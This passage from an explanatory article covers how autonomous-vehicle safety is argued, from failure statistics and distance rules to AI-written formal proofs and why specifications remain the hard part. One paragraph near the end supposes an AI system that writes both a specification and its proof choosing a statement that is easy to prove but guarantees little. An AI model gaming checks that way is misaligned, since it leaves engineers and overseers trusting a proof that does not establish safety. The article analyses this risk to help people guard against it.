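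That calculation holds only if the two systems fail independently. If one in a hundred of the camera system's misses has a cause that also defeats the other system, such as heavy spray or an object that neither has learned to recognise, both fail together once in a million hours, a hundred times as often as calculated. Measuring this overlap takes a great deal of driving, so the formal approach reduces the statistical problem but does not remove it.

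Software updates also complicate statistical evidence of safety. Companies test the new version by replaying recorded traffic, but the recorded drivers cannot react when it behaves differently from the old one. A simulator has to supply their reactions, and the highway study showed that simulated drivers can be misleading.

NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes an AI driving model paired with independent safety checks. An earlier NVIDIA rule, Safety Force Field, works on the same principle as RSS. In *Safety Forcefield Verification*, a poster from an internship at the company, Vorbach describes the rule as provably safe under an assumption, then measures how well it tolerates other vehicle models and roads. That seems the right way to divide the work between proof and measurement. In practice, the companies disagree about how much of a car's risk a distance rule can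 remove, which depends on how often the car perceives its surroundings correctly.

### Proofs written by AI

Much of the objection to proofs has been that they are expensive, but AI is quickly making them cheaper. Early in this shift, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Anthropic's coding agent could complete many complex proof steps but still needed an expert to manage the project.

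By October 2026, verification projects had become much larger. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, made with the verification company Theorem. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs programs on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. Each existing test became a specification, and the resulting theorem establishes that for every input under 64 MB the program ends normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

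The proofs cover 239 entry points on a modelled RISC-V processor running Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They total about 180 million lines for the proof assistant Rocq. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives a typical size of 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. The proofs are too long for a person to read, but nobody has to, because Rocq's core checks them. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that years of testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat.

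AI-written proofs have had a smaller trial on vehicle software. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes an automated workflow at GitHub that studies a codebase, writes specifications and proves theorems in Lean with almost no human work. It produced more than 1,200 theorems on three codebases and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. No published AI-written proof appears to cover the collision avoidance of a production car or an airliner.

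### Why cheap proofs leave the specification open

The library proofs could start from a property every program should have, that it does not crash, but driving has no such ready-made property. As the designers of RSS found, a car in traffic cannot guarantee that it will never hit anything, and every workable substitute for that guarantee includes choices about braking, visibility and other people's behaviour.

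A proof can be correct even when those choices are wrong. The software in Uber's test car waited one second before braking hard because its engineers had designed it that way, so a proof that the code matched the design would have succeeded.

An example outside driving is a version of the compression library zlib that was verified in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports that fuzzing the code exposed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, which the proofs relied on without verifying it. jmason.ie (2026) quotes the finding that a missing specification also caused a denial-of-service fault. Neither bug contradicted any theorem. In a car, the sensor drivers would correspond to the runtime, and a rule nobody wrote down would correspond to the missing specification.

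Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but the figures from the NASA study support their argument. Running the proofs took only about four days out of three months of work. Finding the properties, stating them precisely and writing down the physical assumptions took 1.25 person-months, six times as long.

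An AI system can also draft specifications, as the GitHub workflow does. If the same system writes both the specification and the proof, it can choose a statement that is easy to prove but guarantees little, such as that a car obeys the speed limit in a model where it never moves. A person then has to read the specification, which is far shorter than the proof.

Proofs that are easy to produce can still help find bad specifications, provided there is something independent to check the specifications against. Dutle and colleagues found the error in the ADS-B standard by trying to prove that its rules led to the correct position. In the NASA study, two requirements for the autopilot's modes turned out to conflict. If proofs were easy, a developer could test every rule against every other rule after each change, and could vary the assumptions to see which ones the car's safety depends on.

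Engineers still have to make some decisions that a prover cannot settle. At Bosch and Cariad, they had to choose how aggressively the simulated drivers could behave. If they had allowed too little aggression, the checker would have missed real crashes, and with too much, no planner could have passed.
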